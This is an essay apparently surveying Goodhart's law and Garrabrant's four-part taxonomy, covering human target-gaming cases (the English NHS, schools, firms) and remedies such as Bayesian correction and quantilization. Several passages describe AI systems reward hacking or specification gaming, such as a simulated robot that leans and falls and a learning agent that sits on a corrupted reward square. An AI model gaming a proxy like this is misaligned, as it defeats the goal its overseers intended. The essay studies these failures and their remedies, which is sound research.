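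Using the model for prediction is harder because an employer has to know which activities raise the measure, by how much, and how much effort each takes the agent. The employer can't use the model to discover an activity nobody has thought of, such as test drilling. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, hoped to avoid part of this difficulty by applying the model to AI systems, whose scoring rules researchers can often inspect.

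### Collecting and sorting the cases

Scholars of management and public administration mostly collected examples and sorted them. In 1956 V. F. Ridgway sorted the harmful effects of performance measurement by type of measure, which could be single, multiple or a composite that combines several into one score. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which Steven Kerr published in 1975, covers cases ranging from soldiers and doctors to the directors of orphanages. Kerr sorted by cause, and put much of the blame on the people who design the rewards. He thought they become fascinated with "objective" criteria and give too much weight to behaviour that is easy to see.

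Neither Ridgway nor Kerr used mathematics. Gibbons found it embarrassing that the classic single-task model couldn't express Kerr's title. A model with two tasks can easily do so. If the goal depends only on a₁ and the measure only on a₂, paying for the measure creates no value. Gibbons also repeated some newer cases that he had collected with Baker and Kevin Murphy. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make growth look steady. At the retailer Sears, mechanics on commission misled customers into buying unnecessary car repairs, until the company abolished the scheme in 1992.

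Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, drew up a more detailed typology, mainly from British public services:

- *Tunnel vision*: managers concentrate on what the indicators cover and neglect the rest.
- *Suboptimization*: managers pursue their own unit's objectives at the expense of the whole organization. Local benefit offices resisted a new computer system because retraining staff would have made it harder to meet their targets for settling claims quickly.
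- *Myopia*: managers pursue short-term targets at the expense of long-term aims.
- *Measure fixation*: managers pursue the indicator instead of the outcome it stands for.
- *Misrepresentation*: staff report figures creatively or falsify them.
- *Misinterpretation*: the people in charge draw the wrong conclusions from the data.
- *Gaming*: managers hold back this year so that next year's target will be easier.
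- *Ossification*: a rigid scheme makes it harder for the organization to respond to new circumstances.

Most of the headings name a behaviour, but Smith also grouped them by cause. He traced several to a mismatch between managers' goals and the organization's, or to things that nobody can measure properly. He attributed misinterpretation and gaming to a failure by the people in charge to process the data correctly. Smith used no equations in the typology, though he borrowed the language of principals and agents from economics.

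Smith's most useful contribution may be his comparison of remedies, which showed that fixing one problem can worsen another. Managers who expect to stay in post for a long time have more reason to care about long-term results, which reduces myopia, but they also have more to gain from keeping future targets easy. Some remedies, such as involving staff at all levels in designing the scheme and keeping it under constant review, helped with many of the problems.

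### Targets in the English health service

In 2001 the British government began to rate English health care organizations from zero to three stars, using about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated organizations faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the system with Soviet planning and looked for three problems that economists had documented there. *Ratchet effects* occur when planners base next year's target on this year's results, so managers avoid doing too well. *Threshold effects* occur when everyone faces the same target, so those already above it can let their performance slip. *Output distortions* occur when managers hit targets by neglecting important things that nobody measures. It is hard to reduce the first two at the same time, because basing targets on each unit's past results weakens threshold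 effects but strengthens ratchet effects, while a common target does the reverse.

Bevan and Hood also sorted people by motive. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" don't volunteer them but don't manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's broad aims but game the targets if they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and falsify data to hide what they are doing. Targets can work well if saints and honest triers remain common, or if good measures cover enough of the government's main priorities that gaming does little harm. Bevan and Hood thought these conditions were hard to meet, and worried that people would learn from experience that honesty isn't rewarded. They used Greek letters for measured and unmeasured areas of performance, but derived no results from them. They cited Goodhart, and Holmstrom and Milgrom, for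 the theory.

Motives are hard to observe. Bevan and Hood pointed out that if an organization reports that it has met its targets, the government can't tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured services have suffered, whether staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone has changed the data. For example, to meet a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, some practices reportedly stopped taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead, so patients who wanted an appointment the following week couldn't make one.

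The ambulance data were a rare case in which gaming could be detected from the figures alone. Services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes, and reported performance improved sharply once the target counted towards the star ratings. If crews drive as fast as they can, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly through the eight-minute mark, since nothing about the journeys changes there. Some services showed this pattern, but others had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. The spike is good evidence of false recording in the services that had it, but it doesn't show how much of the overall improvement was false.

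Services could also meet the target without falsifying anything. The arrival of any vehicle counted as a response, even a motorbike sent to a patient who needed to go to hospital. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them there. Yet a summary of Bevan's research by LSE, where he taught, listed ambulance response times among measures that staff can't easily manipulate, in contrast to police targets. Arrival times may well be easier to verify than the quality of policing, but the spike and the motorbikes suggest that they are easier to manipulate than LSE's summary implies.

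### Seven ways to raise a test score

Education researchers had a further reason to sort behaviour, because they wanted to know which gains in test scores to believe. In 2001 Daniel Koretz, Daniel McCaffrey and Laura Hamilton distinguished seven ways in which teachers respond to high-stakes tests. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder or teach more effectively, all of which should produce real learning. They can also cheat, which produces none. The other three responses fall in between: teachers can move time from one topic to another (reallocation), match their lessons to the test's content (alignment), or prepare pupils for the style and details of its questions (coaching).

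Whether these intermediate responses inflate scores depends on what people take the scores to mean. If a teacher drops a topic to spend more time on fractions, the gain may be real if the topic was unimportant, but if it matters and isn't on the test, the score overstates what the pupils have learned. Koretz and his colleagues modelled a score as a weighted sum of many pieces of knowledge and skill. Scores become inflated when pupils improve mainly on pieces that count for more in the test than in the conclusions people draw from it.

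Baker's model also compares the weights in a measure with the weights in a goal. But Baker wanted to know what an agent will do when pay depends on the measure, while Koretz and his colleagues wanted to know what we can infer from a higher score after the teacher has responded. Their typology sorts by behaviour, which is useful because different behaviours affect how far we should trust the scores in different ways.

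### When nobody is gaming

Almost all of this work assumes that somebody responds to the measure out of self-interest, though not necessarily dishonestly. The builder who rushes the job and the teacher who drills test tricks are doing what the contract rewards. If the teacher ignored the bonus, there would be no distortion for the multitask model to explain.

There were partial exceptions. What Smith called misinterpretation can occur even when every manager is honest, for example if politicians compare schools without allowing for differences between their pupils. Bevan and Hood treated measurement problems separately from gaming, and noted that letting a part of performance stand for the whole is risky even if nobody games the targets. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) argued that measurement can do harm even when people have the best intentions, and put much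 of the blame on using measures for control.

These exceptions concern people who misread the figures, or well-meaning staff who follow them too closely. A proxy can also fail when the figures are accurate and nobody reacts to it. Manheim gave the example of colleges that select students by their high school grades. Pupils who choose easier classes tend to get higher grades, so selection alone may leave the colleges with students who care more about grades than about learning, even if no pupil changes their behaviour because of the admissions policy.

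Statisticians and decision analysts had studied failures that come from choosing in this way, including the optimizer's curse, but largely apart from the research on incentives and targets. None of the typologies of gaming described here has a separate category for such failures.

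## Regressional and extremal Goodhart: failures that come from selection

A parent who picks the top school in a league table may be disappointed because its score was partly luck (regressional Goodhart) or because the usual relation between scores and quality doesn't hold at the top (extremal Goodhart). If the only problem is luck, the parent should still choose the top school but expect it to be a bit worse than its score suggests. If the top school is unlike the others, perhaps because it admits only pupils who have already passed a similar test, the parent may do better with a school slightly further down.

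### Choosing by a noisy score

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote the regressional variant as:

M = G + noise

High G and high noise both raise M, so picking options with a high M selects for both. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017), an earlier version of Garrabrant's taxonomy, uses the case where the noise is normally distributed and independent of G, and both have mean zero and variance 1. An option with M = 3 then has an expected G of 1.5, because G and the noise vary equally and each accounts for half of M on average.

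The option is still a good choice. One with M = 2 has an expected G of only 1, and the option with the higher M is the better of the two about 69% of the time. Garrabrant therefore advised choosing the option with the highest M and correcting the estimate if it matters. Someone with a second measurement whose error is independent can choose by the first and use the second to estimate G. Machine learning researchers do this when they keep back some data to test the program they have chosen. A proxy that correlates more closely with the goal also helps, but Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect "cannot be avoided" as long as the proxy is inexact.

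Without a second measurement, one can calculate the correction. If G is normally distributed among the options with mean m and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then:

expected G = m + (M − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this a Bayesian estimate, because it combines the measurement with prior knowledge of what such options are usually like. Economists had long used the same fraction. In Lucas's model, it determines how strongly a producer responds to a rise in the price of her own product, part of which may just reflect general inflation.

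### An effect with many names

Garrabrant listed regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and "tails come apart" as instances of the regressional variant. Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the 1880s, when he found that very tall parents usually have tall children, but not as tall as themselves. In 1971, E. C. Capen and two colleagues analysed the winner's curse among companies bidding on oil.

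James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They imagined an analyst who estimates the value of three options, each worth zero. The analyst's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

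The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in this case, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high on average.

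Andrew Gelman and two colleagues independently found the same bias in decision trees and published it in 2007. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman recalled that their paper had received three citations in almost 20 years, and thought its dry title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", might be partly to blame. He also stressed that the curse makes the estimates too optimistic but doesn't mean the optimizer is making bad decisions.

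Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, asked why the best basketball players are not the tallest. In Lewis's toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. For every 10 people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 500 at three. The 10 are richer on average, but a few of the 500 will also be extremely conscientious, so the richest person probably comes from the larger group. Regression to the mean implies that the option we chose is worse than it looks, while Lewis's model implies that we probably missed a better one. We don't know which one we missed, though, so Lewis concluded that the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

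Eliezer Yudkowsky had already connected these effects with Goodhart's law in *Goodhart's Curse*. He coined that term for the combination of the law with the optimizer's curse, in which someone who optimizes a proxy hard enough tends to find the places where it is too high. The error grows with the number of options. In the model with equal variances, the option with the highest M out of 10 has an average M of 2.2, which overstates G by 1.1. With 1,000 options, the average M is 4.6, which overstates G by 2.3. But G also doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3, so the longer search was still worthwhile. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a normal distribution can be harmless in this way, and that nobody had yet convincingly explained when the curse applies.

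Garrabrant therefore added little to the regressional variant, because the effect, the formula, the remedy and the link to Goodhart's law all existed before his post. He did partly answer Yudkowsky's open question by setting this mostly harmless mechanism alongside others that do more damage.

### When the highest score is the wrong choice

The advice to choose the highest M assumes the noise is about equally large for every option. Yudkowsky gave an example in which it isn't. Five options are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a losing option about 90% of the time.

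The Bayesian formula can prevent this. The ten true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. If we treat them as roughly normal, the formula corrects a precise estimate of $12 to $11.70 and an imprecise estimate of $95 to −$2.80, which reverses their ranking as well as lowering both.

Demski and Garrabrant also found a case in which the Bayesian estimate improves the choice. G has variance 1, and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An option with M = 12 almost certainly has a G of 2, and an option with M = −7 almost certainly has a G of 3, so the lower M is better. If we choose between two random options, the expected G is 0.28 using M alone and 0.56 using the Bayesian estimate.

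Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four variants. This is true of the simple model, but not of every noise distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that long-tailed errors can make optimization counterproductive.

The Bayesian remedy also needs accurate inputs. If the analyst thought the imprecise estimates had a standard deviation of $10, the formula would reduce the $95 estimate to about $64, and the analyst would still pick a losing option. Yudkowsky expected a search over many options to find this kind of mistake in the prior or the assumed variances. Demski and Garrabrant added that the calculation is often too hard to carry out, and that it can be trusted only if the prior accounts for the true state of affairs.

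### The objection that this isn't Goodhart's law

In December 2019, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, another LessWrong post, argued that the regressional variant doesn't belong in the taxonomy. Suppose a coach picks players by height alone, and taller players really are better on average, even at the top of the range. Because height is an imperfect guide, the coach won't find the best player. But height is no worse a guide than it was before the coach used it, so it hasn't ceased to be a good measure, and no statistical regularity has collapsed. The post suggested either dropping the variant or widening the definition of Goodhart's law to include it. Its preferred definition counts only failures beyond the error inherent in any imperfect correlation, though the post acknowledged that this error can be larger than people intuitively expect.

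Manheim replied in a comment that his later work already accepted or addressed many of the post's points. He recommended the 2018 paper, where the connection with Lewis's diverging tails is clearer, and a newer series of posts that might clarify the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart. In the comment, he didn't directly argue that the regressional variant deserves Goodhart's name.

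The 2018 paper defines a Goodhart effect as a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy, so whether selection produces one depends on how the relationship is measured. In the model with equal variances, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all options but only 0.31 among options with M above 3. Yet each extra point of M still adds half a point to the expected value of G. The critical post mentioned this weakening of the correlation, which statisticians call range restriction, but expressed doubt that Garrabrant had it in mind. Someone choosing between options needs to know how much G to expect from an extra point of M, and by that standard the post's objection is right about the simple model. The objection is weaker when the noise is unequal. In Yudkowsky's example, the highest estimates are a worse guide than the rest because they come mostly from the options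 the analyst knows least about.

The history of the taxonomy probably explains the awkward fit. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant divided Yudkowsky's concept, which included the optimizer's curse by definition, into levels, the first of which was regression to the mean. By the end of the year he was presenting the mechanisms as variants of Goodhart's law, with regression still among them.

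### Beyond the usual range

Extremal Goodhart can arise when someone observes a relation between M and G under ordinary conditions, then selects for values of M so high that the conditions are no longer ordinary. It doesn't require noise. Manheim and Garrabrant divided the variant into two cases.

In *model insufficiency*, the true relation is the same everywhere, but people use a simplified version that is accurate only in the range they have observed. Suppose G = M − 0.1M², and all the available data have M between 0 and 1. In that range, the line G = 0.9M + 0.02 is never off by more than 0.02, so an analyst with slightly noisy measurements would have no reason to suspect a curve.

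| M | G predicted by the line | True G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 7.22 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9.02 | 0 |

Some optimization pressure helps, since G rises until M reaches 5. After that, every increase in M lowers G, and at M = 10 the whole gain is gone. The usual correction for noise wouldn't solve this. Halving every prediction would make the analyst less confident but would still leave M = 10 at the top of the list.

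In a *change in regime*, the relation changes beyond some point, so even a perfect model of the observed range fails past it. Manheim and Garrabrant gave the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. An engineer who has learned how measured wind speed relates to damage will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. They also noted that the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

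Their formula for this case sets G equal to M + x when M is at or below a threshold a, and to M + y when M is above it. If x is 0, y is −6 and a is 10, G drops from 10 to about 4 as M crosses the threshold. G then rises again, and passes 10 once M is above 16. If x and y are constants, the formula describes a sudden loss that further optimization would eventually reverse. It would describe lasting harm only if the slope changed as well.

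### The tall player and the tallest man

Garrabrant's readers looked for one example that would cover all the variants, and found the clearest contrast in basketball. A randomly chosen man who is seven feet tall (2.13 m) would probably play quite well, but not as well as the best professional, who at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m). This is regressional Goodhart, because height is only one of the things that make a good player. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and died at 22. A coach who extended the usual trend to Wadlow's height would have expected a superb player. This is extremal Goodhart, because the trend doesn't hold at that height.

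One useful way to tell regressional from extremal failures is to check whether options with a higher M are still better on average. A seven-footer is likely to be better at basketball than someone of average height, but Wadlow wasn't. The test isn't perfect, since very unequal noise can also make higher values worse on average. Garrabrant told one reader that the variants can't be separated completely, because the regressional effect is always present.

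Lewis had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2014, also using basketball. Before explaining why tails diverge, Lewis considered a "too much of a good thing" account, in which the agility a player loses to extra height eventually outweighs the benefit of being taller. Lewis thought such hidden trade-offs were common, but that tails diverge in too many cases for trade-offs to be the general explanation.

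### A boundary that the correlation hides

Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example. M and G are correlated and normally distributed, but only points with M² + G² < n are possible, so all options lie inside a circle of radius √n. As someone searches through more and more options for the highest M, both M and G improve at first. Eventually the search reaches the edge of the circle, where M is close to √n and G is close to zero. (Garrabrant's post put this point at M = n, which would lie outside the circle for any large n. A reader of *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gave the bound correctly.)

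Suppose n is 25, both variables have variance 1 before the circle cuts them off, and their correlation is 0.8. The average G at a given M then rises to about 2.7 near M = 3.7, falls to 2.0 at M = 4.5 and reaches zero at M = 5. Fewer than one option in 100 million has an M above 4.5, so a sample of a few thousand would show a strong correlation and no sign of the decline. This is why Demski and Garrabrant considered the extremal variant, which may be completely invisible under weak optimization, harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

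Limited resources can create a similar boundary. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagined someone who values happiness and beauty equally but measures only happiness. The available resources can produce 3 units of each, or 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty if they all go to happiness. Maximizing the proxy lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 2 of each. Neth reserved the term "proxy failure" for cases in which the true value eventually goes down, so the same proxy can fail from one starting point and not from another.

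### What was already known about extremes

Statisticians had warned about extrapolation long before 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledged that their extremal variant includes what statisticians and machine learning researchers call out-of-sample prediction. Econometricians had also studied regime changes. In 1958 Richard Quandt published a method for estimating a relation that follows one line up to an unknown point and another line after it.

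In most work on extrapolation, though, forecasters choose to look beyond their data. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves people beyond their data even if they only meant to pick a good option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had already made this point in January 2016, in *Another view of quantilizers*. She wrote that a metric often stops being correlated with an objective at the metric's extreme values, and described this as a form of Goodhart's law. Her example was a paperclip factory. Output is usually a sign that the factory is serving its owner, but a factory with extremely high output is probably doing something the owner wouldn't want.

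The central idea of extremal Goodhart was therefore circulating at Garrabrant's institute almost two years before his post. Manheim and Garrabrant's two subcases added modestly to it by applying a distinction from statistics to selection. The distinction matters in practice because a more flexible model may help if the original is too simple, but a regime change requires data from the new regime or knowledge of how it works.

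*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) takes the second approach. It considers AI developers who train a model on an easily obtained substitute for the reward they care about. Before training, they choose a sample of outputs, obtain the true reward for each and use these labels to recalibrate the substitute. The paper concentrates on which outputs to sample, because the method's guarantees depend on how accurate the recalibrated reward is on outputs like those sampled.

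### Quantilization

Taylor had also proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know where the proxy fails. MIRI announced it in November 2015 as *quantilization*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people have reason to trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction, instead of taking the highest-ranked one.

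An example from *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* shows why this can work. M takes each whole number from 0 to 1,000 equally often. G equals M, except when M is 1,000, where G is zero. The correlation between M and G is 0.994, yet the highest M gives the lowest G.

| Picking at random from | Average G |
|---|---|
| All 1,001 options | 499 |
| The top 100 | 940.5 |
| The top 45 | 955.8 |
| The top 10 | 895.5 |
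| The top 2 | 499.5 |
| The top option only | 0 |

The guarantee holds because a quantilizer that uses the top tenth can't take any action more than ten times as often as the base distribution would. Its expected cost is therefore at most ten times the base distribution's, however the costs are spread among the actions. Demski and Garrabrant stated the same result for overestimates. If the proxy overstates the goal by at most c on average under the base distribution, it overstates the goal by at most c/f on average under a quantilizer that uses the top fraction f. In the table, c is about 1, and the top 10 options are about 1% of the total, so the bound is 100. The actual overestimate is also 100, because the one bad option is among the ten.

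Setting f well, however, requires knowing roughly how large the average error is. In this example, going from the top 100 to the top 45 improves the result, but going to the top 2 loses nearly all the benefit, while M keeps rising. Demski and Garrabrant worried that people would keep reducing f because performance seemed to improve, until it suddenly collapsed. They also asked where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. The guarantee also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. If a quantilizer makes ten choices, each from the top tenth, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

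Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the proxy can understate the goal. Without one, a few actions that are much better than they look could offset disastrous ones in the average error. If the proxy can understate the goal without limit but overstate it only so far, either plain imitation of the demonstrations or plain optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

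Carey then tested quantilizers based on human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so a program that optimized the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the optimizers in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did much better at hopping than plain imitation of the human players, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

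*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, reported an earlier test. Programs moved around a small grid where some squares gave a true reward of 0.9, and one gave an apparent reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learning program spent almost all its time on the false square. A quantilizing program collected a similar apparent reward but a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. Krakovna had therefore worked on this remedy months before Garrabrant's taxonomy appeared, and almost a year before she published her master list.

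Staying close to trusted behaviour doesn't help if the proxy is badly wrong about outputs near that behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculated the effects of optimization exactly for a small set of outputs with known rewards. Optimizing one proxy raised the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but stronger optimization brought it back down to 0.40. A second proxy badly overrated an output that the system could easily reach from its starting point. Optimizing this proxy lowered the true reward immediately, and even a method that could make only limited changes ended up at 0.04.

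Quantilization also gives up value when there is no extreme to avoid. Suppose there are 1,000 options with equal, normally distributed noise. The option with the highest M has an average G of 2.3, but a random pick from the top tenth has an average G of only 1.2. Someone who treats a regressional problem as an extremal one therefore loses almost half of the benefit, and the opposite mistake could be far worse. Lewis had separated the two explanations and Taylor had found a remedy for one of them, but Garrabrant's post described both problems together and gave a remedy for each. That pairing is the best argument that the taxonomy added to what people already knew about selection.

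## Causal and adversarial Goodhart: failures that come from intervention and from other agents

A parent who chooses a school from a league table doesn't change any of the schools, but a head teacher who tries to raise a school's score does change something, and so may the teachers, pupils and publishers who learn that the score matters. In Garrabrant's terms, the failure is causal if someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, and adversarial if another agent, with its own goal, exploits the use of the proxy. Economists had worked on both problems for decades, so the taxonomy competes with a strong body of existing work here.

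### Three places to intervene

Suppose a primary school wants children who understand what they read. It measures this with a spelling test, because children who understand more usually spell better. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished three ways in which someone can break such a correlation by acting on it. In the school they would look like this, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

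- *Shared cause*: Reading at home improves both understanding and spelling, so one arrow runs from home reading to G and another from home reading to M. The school persuades every family to read for an hour a night. Both skills improve, but the children now differ in spelling only for other reasons, such as a good memory for letters, so the test no longer shows who understands more.
- *Intermediary*: Understanding a text helps a child to learn the words in it, and knowing the words raises the score, so the arrows run from G to word knowledge to M. The school drills the word list until every child knows it. Scores rise whether or not understanding does.
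- *Metric manipulation*: A teacher changes the marks. It makes no difference which arrows led to M before, because the teacher now sets it directly.

Only the second and third cases match the failure in Garrabrant's post, where the proxy rises and the goal doesn't. To see why, let X be how much a child reads at home:

M = X + e₁

G = X + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects each skill. If X, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 1, the correlation between M and G is 0.5. The school could then get scores of 4 in three ways:

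| What the school does | Average M | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out children who already score 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Raises every child's home reading to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Changes every mark to 4 | 4 | 0 |

Acting on the shared cause gives the best result in the table, even though it reduces the correlation between M and G to zero. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because the correlation collapses, but they acknowledge that the overall outcome may be no worse. They also describe the metric as losing its causal relationship with the goal, although with a shared cause it never had one. The harm comes later, if the school keeps using spelling scores to decide which children need help with reading.

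### Seeing a high score and causing one

By Garrabrant's diagnostic, a failure is causal if it goes away when you sample cases where the proxy is already high rather than raising the proxy yourself. The first and last rows of the table allow this comparison. Children who score 4 unaided have an average G of 2, which is below 4 only because of the noise in the score. Children whose marks the teacher changed have an average G of zero. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, these averages are E(G | M = 4) and E(G | do(M = 4)), where "do" means that somebody set the value.

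Economists drew this distinction in the 1940s. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traced it to a 1943 paper in which Trygve Haavelmo contrasted passive prediction with government planning. Haavelmo's model had equations for consumption, investment and income. To find what consumption would be if the government held income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending, he changed the equation for income and left the other two alone. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold went further and deleted the equation for the controlled variable. Pearl and others later did the same in diagrams by deleting every arrow that leads into that variable. Metric manipulation is this operation applied to M. Heckman and Pinto (2015), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, considered Haavelmo's papers of 1943 and 1944 the first rigorous treatment of causality.

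In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) also explained why some relations survive a change and others don't. He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and measuring how its top speed depends on the gas pedal. The result might be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a prescribed speed, but it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. He said such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch, and defined a relation's degree of autonomy as the share of possible economic structures in which it would hold. A relation with little autonomy can still last for years if nothing disturbs it. For example, spelling scores may correlate with understanding, and so identify weak readers, every year until the school starts drilling the word list.

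Lucas identified one way such relations are disturbed: people change their plans when policy changes. Pearl reads his critique as showing that economists must use their models to evaluate the whole policy, including its side effects, not just a change in one variable.

That reading helps with a puzzling claim by Manheim and Garrabrant, who wrote that causal Goodhart "does not require any uncertainty" or misunderstanding. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The old relation breaks down however well the planner understood it, but a planner who had included the windmills' own effect in the calculation wouldn't have built too many. So the planner is disappointed only if they made a mistake, even though the correlation can collapse without one. Later in the same section, Manheim and Garrabrant themselves attributed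 causal effects to poor understanding or a lack of foresight.

Like this tradition, the taxonomy distinguishes predicting from intervening and uses arrow diagrams, but it leaves out the calculations. The paper's bibliography has seven entries, none of them by Haavelmo, Lucas or Pearl, though a footnote mentions the Lucas critique. Garrabrant's advice was to choose among existing cases where possible, and otherwise to check by statistical methods that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. This advice is sound, but an econometrician would already have known it. Garrabrant more or less acknowledged this when he remarked that people who warn that correlation doesn't imply causation are usually pointing out a risk of causal Goodhart. Researchers are still working on how to model causal Goodhart. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, named causality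 as a central question in formalizing the law.

Garrabrant had trouble finding examples of causal Goodhart in 2017. Most of those he could think of, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded obnoxious to him. He also suggested a person who avoids the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy, but he wasn't sure it fit. He couldn't think of a good AI example. He thought most AI systems didn't act in the kind of environment where the problem would arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. His readers suggested a basketball team that gives its players high-heeled shoes because tall players do better. The 2018 paper listed ignoring causality among the errors of machine learning, but its examples were still about teachers and windmills. This is an awkward gap for a taxonomy that came out of AI safety, although it may have had more to do with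 the AI systems of the time than with causal Goodhart itself.

### When someone else knows the proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant divided the adversarial variant by whether the regulator (whoever uses the proxy) also rewards people for raising it. When it does not, they called the failure *adversarial misalignment*. The agent knows that the regulator will select by the proxy, M, and applies selection pressure first. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gave the example of electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization procedure. A company that owns power plants can time its maintenance to move prices in its favour, and Enron did this legally.

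They gave one formal model of this, which they called "Campbell's law":

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The regulator (R) chooses a metric, and the agent (A) chooses its own after seeing it. Suppose a ministry rewards schools with high scores, and a score is the sum of real learning (G_R) and test tricks (X). A publisher wants to sell workbooks (G_A), so it tries to make sales correlate with test tricks, for instance by filling its workbook with them. When the ministry then selects high-scoring schools, it also selects schools that bought the workbook.

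Manheim and Garrabrant added that if X is normally distributed with mean µ, the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero across all situations and becomes positive only among those the regulator selects. They didn't say how X relates to G_A. If the two are independent, which seems to be the intention, then:

covariance of G_A and M_A = µ × (variance of G_A)

The correlation is therefore zero only if µ is zero. If µ and the standard deviation of X are both 1, and G_A averages zero, the correlation is 0.71 before the regulator does anything. Manheim repeated the claim in the multiparty paper and concluded that the agent's metric is purely parasitic, with no use apart from the victim's actions. That conclusion holds only when X averages zero.

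The slip is easy to repair. Let G_R, G_A and X be independent and normal, each with mean zero and variance 1. Among situations where M_R is 3, the correlation between G_A and M_A is 0.90, so the mechanism works as described. Suppose the agent first removes every situation in which M_A is below 1. If the regulator then picks one with M_R = 3 from the rest, the average G_A is about 1.2 instead of zero, while the average G_R falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. The regulator loses a little because the agent has favoured extreme values of X, which make the score noisier. For the regulator to lose more, the two goals would have to conflict directly, as they do in Garrabrant's post, where both depend on the same resources.

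The label is also misleading. Campbell's employment officers wanted to protect their ratings, and the Texarkana contractors were paid for higher scores. Most of Campbell's cases involve such incentives, so they belong with the paper's other kind of adversarial failure.

### Cobra effects

According to a popular story, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them, and there were soon more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant, who called the story "supposed", used its name for failures in which the regulator rewards the agent for raising the metric:

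new G_A = old G_A + M_R

In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent acts on a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or that had never varied before. The Texarkana contractors did this when they taught pupils the answers. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent only selects cases, which worsens regressional Goodhart or brings about extremal Goodhart. Campbell reported a rumoured example, in which a programme admits only the children who did worst on a first test. An inspector would find no cheating in the classroom. The paper named this kind of gaming, for which the older typologies had no category.

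The cobra equation is the multitask contract with the pay rate fixed at 1 and no cost of effort. The best pay rate in Gibbons's example was 0.5, but the cobra equation can't be used to find a best rate. If effort costs nothing, the agent will push the metric up without limit, and the regulator has no reason to prefer a small bonus to a large one.

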